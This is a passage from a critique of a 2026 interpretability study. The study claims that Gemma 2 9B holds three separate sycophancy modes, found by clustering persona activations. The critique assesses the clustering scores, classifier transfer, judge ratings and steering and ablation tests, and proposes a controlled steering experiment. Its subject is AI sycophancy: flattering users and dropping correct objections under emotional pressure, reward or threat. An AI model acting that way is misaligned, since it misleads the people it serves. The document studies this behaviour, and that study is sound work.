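| All four, after removal | 18 | 1.000 | 0.751 | 1.000 |
| All four, after removal | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Three sycophantic, after removal | 18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Three sycophantic, after removal | 22 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.571 |
| Three sycophantic, before removal | 18 | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.949 |
| Three sycophantic, before removal | 22 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.531 |

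The appendix containing these results doesn't define "removal". It most likely means removing what each situation contributes to all of its activations, which is the purpose of subtracting the baseline. But if the researchers subtracted the neutral activation, the neutral persona's vectors would all be zero, and finding that cluster would be trivial. Subtracting each situation's average over the four personas would avoid this problem. The four-persona results mean different things depending on which baseline was subtracted, so the paper should specify it.

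Spectral clustering did worst at layer 18 and HDBSCAN at layer 22. Jain and colleagues blame the spectral failure on ambiguous links around the neutral persona. Those links could explain the score of 0.751, but not the lowest spectral score, 0.498, which comes from data without that persona. Removal raised the 0.498 to 1.000, so the more likely cause is that the graph linked prompts about similar situations.

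Their explanation for HDBSCAN, that it merged the warm and conflict-avoidant groups at layer 22, fits the numbers much better. Merging two of four equal groups and getting everything else right gives an ARI of 0.714, and merging two of three gives 0.571. These are exactly the scores after removal. The persona texts may partly explain the merge, since the warm persona is also instructed to avoid conflict "above all else".

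### What the perfect score measures

A perfect ARI here means that k-means, given the number of groups, recovered which persona text the researchers had put in each prompt. Three fixed texts on any subject might produce the same result.

Other work suggests that the category of a system prompt is easy to identify from activations. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 17 models 100 questions under 20 system prompts from five categories, including personas, output formats and safety instructions. For 14 of the models, including Gemma 2 9B, they subtracted the activations without a system prompt from those with one and trained a classifier to identify the prompt's category from the difference. Its accuracy was at least 85% at every layer of all 14 models and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance.

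The categories were recoverable even when the prompts had little effect on the model. Usama and Chang also measured how much each system prompt changed the pattern of similarities between a model's activations. By their threshold, personas changed this pattern at 50% of layers on average, but safety instructions did so at only 7%, about the same as minimal prompts like "You are an AI."

K-means is a harder test than a trained classifier because it doesn't use the labels, but persona texts that affect the activations strongly enough would still produce clusters that match the labels.

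The silhouette rises from 0.138 at layer 14 to a peak of 0.365 at layer 18, then falls to 0.266 at layer 22 and 0.140 at layer 34. Trained classifiers separate the personas perfectly at all six layers, so the information that distinguishes them is still there when the clusters become less compact. The peak suggests that something in the middle of the model amplifies the differences between personas. But there are no results before layer 14, so we can't tell whether the groups already exist in the first few layers, as they would if they came directly from the words.

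### Reproducibility and gaps

The full clustering results don't include other values of k, clusterings of resampled situations, or simulated data from a single group. Resampling would probably have changed little, since k-means found the same groups at layers 18 and 22. A single-group null model would also be easy to reject, because the researchers put three different texts in the data.

Trying different values of k might have shown that two clusters fit better than three, with the warm and conflict-avoidant personas grouped together, or that one persona contains two groups.

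The first of the four claims behind a behavioural mode, that the partition is reproducible, is therefore well supported for these texts. The study doesn't test other wordings of the personas or any other model.

The second claim is that there are real gaps between the groups. The best evidence is that HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, still found the three sycophantic personas perfectly at layer 18. Jain and colleagues ran spectral clustering on a UMAP reduction, and if they did the same for HDBSCAN, UMAP could have widened the gaps. The HDBSCAN result is good evidence of gaps in the dataset, but weak evidence of gaps in the model's possible responses, because nobody wrote personas in between, such as one that is half warm and half afraid of conflict.

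### Eighty scenarios without personas

Jain and colleagues anticipated the objection that their clusters might follow the persona text. They wrote 80 new scenarios with no persona instructions, 20 for each of the three types of sycophancy and 20 neutral ones, and tested two classifiers on the activations. They trained one on the new scenarios and tested it on held-out ones, and trained the other on the original persona data. The table shows the accuracy for the three sycophantic types, where chance is 33.3%.

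| Layer | Trained on new scenarios | Trained on personas, raw | Trained on personas, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 96.7% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| 18 | 96.7% | 35.0% | 58.3% |
| 22 | 100% | 45.0% | 81.7% |
| 26 | 100% | 33.3% | 65.0% |
| 30 | 100% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| 34 | 100% | 35.0% | 63.3% |

The 96.7% in the first column is weak evidence about sycophancy, because each type of scenario had its own trigger. In the warm scenarios, a vulnerable or emotionally invested person wants reassurance. The ingratiating ones include an offer of recognition, promotion or belonging, and the conflict-avoidant ones include a threat of anger, retaliation or confrontation. A classifier that looked only at the words could probably tell a promotion from a threat.

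*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a rule that would have helped. A classifier on activations is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt and one that always guesses the most common class. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), for example, a classifier on activations identified which of three approaches to giving advice suited a situation with 65.4% balanced accuracy, but a classifier on the input embeddings, before the model had done any processing, reached 59.9%. In *Why2Speak* (2026), activations recorded before the model's written reasoning were only modestly better than the text alone. Jain and colleagues also recorded activations before the model had written anything.

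Transfer from the persona data is a harder test because the classifier never trains on the new scenarios. Its accuracy was close to chance when it was applied directly. Jain and colleagues attribute this to a large shift that any persona text causes. They removed the shift by standardising each dataset with its own means and standard deviations, and accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22.

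Removing a common shift is reasonable, but it requires a set of scenarios, preferably balanced, so it wouldn't work on a single conversation. The 81.7% is also the best result from six layers, which biases it upward. *Why2Speak* avoids this bias by choosing the layer within the training data. Choosing the best layer can't explain the whole result, though, because standardised transfer reached at least 58% at five of the six layers.

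More seriously, the persona texts mention the same triggers as the scenarios. The ingratiating persona agrees in return for "recognition, approval, belonging, or opportunity", and its scenarios offer much the same things. The warm persona seeks reassurance and softens when others are upset or invested in their views. The conflict-avoidant persona fears backlash and confrontation. A classifier that learned to detect these topics in the persona texts could recognise them in the scenarios even if the model had no separate modes.

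Two further results suggest that the persona data and the new scenarios have little in common. The directions from the overall average to each type's average had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12 between the two datasets (83 to 85 degrees apart). When the classifier also had to recognise the neutral scenarios, standardised accuracy at layer 22 fell from 81.7% to 50%, with chance at 25%. The neutral persona was evidently a poor guide to what the model computes when there is no pressure to agree.

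*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that the main direction of variation among persona vectors for deception and sycophancy separated harmful from harmless personas, and also worked as a classifier on several unseen datasets. But recognising three kinds of sycophancy requires much finer distinctions than separating harmful from harmless behaviour.

Jain and colleagues conclude that their classifier detects a genuine representation of the mode, but they also acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations, which is the safer reading. Their test measured activations, not replies, so it doesn't show that the model was sycophantic in any of the 80 scenarios. The third claim, that the clusters follow behaviour and not wording, remains unproven.

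### Differences in the replies

If the personas correspond to separate modes, their effects should differ. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to read 5,000 replies and identify which of the five personas, including the anti-sycophantic one, had produced each. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 57.5% of the time.

Both judges recognised the anti-sycophantic persona most easily, with 92% accuracy. Their average accuracies on the three sycophantic personas were 46% and 51%. GPT-4o-mini mistook about half of the conflict-avoidant replies for warm ones and identified only 18.7% correctly.

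The paper contrasts these scores with the perfect separation in the activations and argues that similar outputs come from different internal states. The comparison favours the activations, because the judges worked from a written rubric while the classifier on activations learned from about 3,000 labelled examples. A text classifier trained on as many replies might do far better than 57.8%.

GPT-4o-mini also scored the replies on six aspects of sycophancy. Three of these, including failure to correct errors, were at or near the maximum for all three sycophantic personas. The personas clearly differed only in flattery, which scored 0.52 for the conflict-avoidant persona, 0.68 for the warm one and 0.82 for the ingratiating one. That difference could be one of degree rather than kind.

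In activation space, the neutral persona's nearest sycophantic neighbour was a conflict-avoidant prompt 85% of the time, although its replies most often resembled ingratiating ones. Jain and colleagues infer that the model is conflict-avoidant by default, perhaps because of its training on human feedback. But the neutral persona instructs the model to be balanced and honest, so it isn't the model's default. The conflict-avoidant persona may also be nearest simply because it changes the activations least, since Jain and colleagues describe its differences as close to the baseline in size. Activations recorded without a persona would be better evidence of the model's default behaviour.

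### Adding and removing directions

Jain and colleagues tested whether the directions are sufficient by adding each persona's eight main directions at layer 18 while the model processed the neutral prompt. They measured how much of the persona's usual effect this reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Persona | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.86 | 2.30 |
| Ingratiating | 0.98 | 0.34 |
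| Conflict-avoidant | 0.40 | 2.32 |

The result for the ingratiating persona is fairly consistent. The results for the other two vary widely. If their values followed a bell curve, adding the directions would have pushed the model the wrong way on about 35% of prompts for the warm persona and 43% for the conflict-avoidant one. The conflict-avoidant mean also depends heavily on the number of directions, at 1.53 with four and 0.12 with sixteen.

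Even the ingratiating result doesn't establish a separate mode, because the paper doesn't report whether the warm persona's directions would have had the same effect. Jain and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the directions can move a prompt from one mode to another.

They tested necessity by removing 32 of a persona's directions and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions changed. On their scale, 0 means no more disruption than removing random directions, and 1 means as much disruption as setting the layer's whole output to zero. The highest value was 0.063, for the warm persona at layer 22, though another way of choosing the directions gave 0.068 for the ingratiating persona. At layer 18, where the clusters were most compact, no value exceeded 0.003.

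These values don't rule out modes, because the test is not very sensitive. Setting a layer's output to zero does so much damage that almost any other effect is small by comparison. The persona text also stays in the prompt, so later layers can recover its information through attention. The test also covers only the first token of the reply, for which the personas may give nearly the same prediction. When the researchers converted the activations at layer 40 into predictions, the predictions for the sycophantic personas were already close to the neutral ones.

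The evidence from attention heads is also weaker than it looks. The paper's abstract says that the modes rely on distinct attention circuitry. For 26 of the 96 heads tested, removal disrupted the model's predictions substantially more under the warm persona than under the other two. No head's removal had a substantially larger effect under either of the other personas. But the model may be more sensitive to any damage under the warm persona. For all six layer 22 heads with published results, removal had its largest effect under that persona. Dividing each head's effect by the persona's average over all heads would correct for such a difference in sensitivity.

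The last of the four claims, that the clusters have different effects, therefore has the least support. The ingratiating directions change the model's behaviour, but there is no evidence yet that the three sets of directions change it differently.

### The experiment that would help most

A study that varied the kind of pressure instead of the persona provides better evidence for separate mechanisms. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that one set of attention heads matters when the user states an opinion and a different set matters when the user only asks something like "Are you sure?". Removing the heads involved in stated opinions greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

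The three personas also differ mainly in what makes them give in, so the most useful experiment would combine their directions with different kinds of pressure:

1. Write ten versions of each persona, including the neutral one, with similar lengths and without naming any trigger. Compute the differences separately for each version.
2. Cluster the differences from five versions, and check whether those from the other five fall into the same groups. If they don't, the clusters depend on wording and there is no reason to continue.
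3. Write 200 new disagreements and give each one three endings, in which the other person is upset, offers a reward or threatens to get angry. The topic is then the same for all three kinds of pressure.
4. Steer the model on these prompts, without any persona, using each cluster's centroid. As controls, use the overall mean and centroids from shuffled assignments, all scaled to the same length.
5. Choose a strength at which the overall mean makes the model give in about half of the time, so that no result is stuck near 0% or 100%.
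6. Have a judge who doesn't know the steering direction record whether the model drops its objection.

If there are three modes, the warm direction should raise the rate of giving in the most when the other person is upset, the ingratiating direction when there is a reward, and the conflict-avoidant direction when there is a threat. With 200 prompts per combination and rates near 50%, each rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect differences of 15 points.

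The researchers could then repeat the steering after removing what each direction shares with the other two. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this in Qwen3 30B for praise and the two kinds of agreement, and could still change each behaviour selectively. If the sycophancy directions lost their selective effects, or if all three worked equally well under every kind of pressure, a single direction for giving in would explain the results better than three modes.
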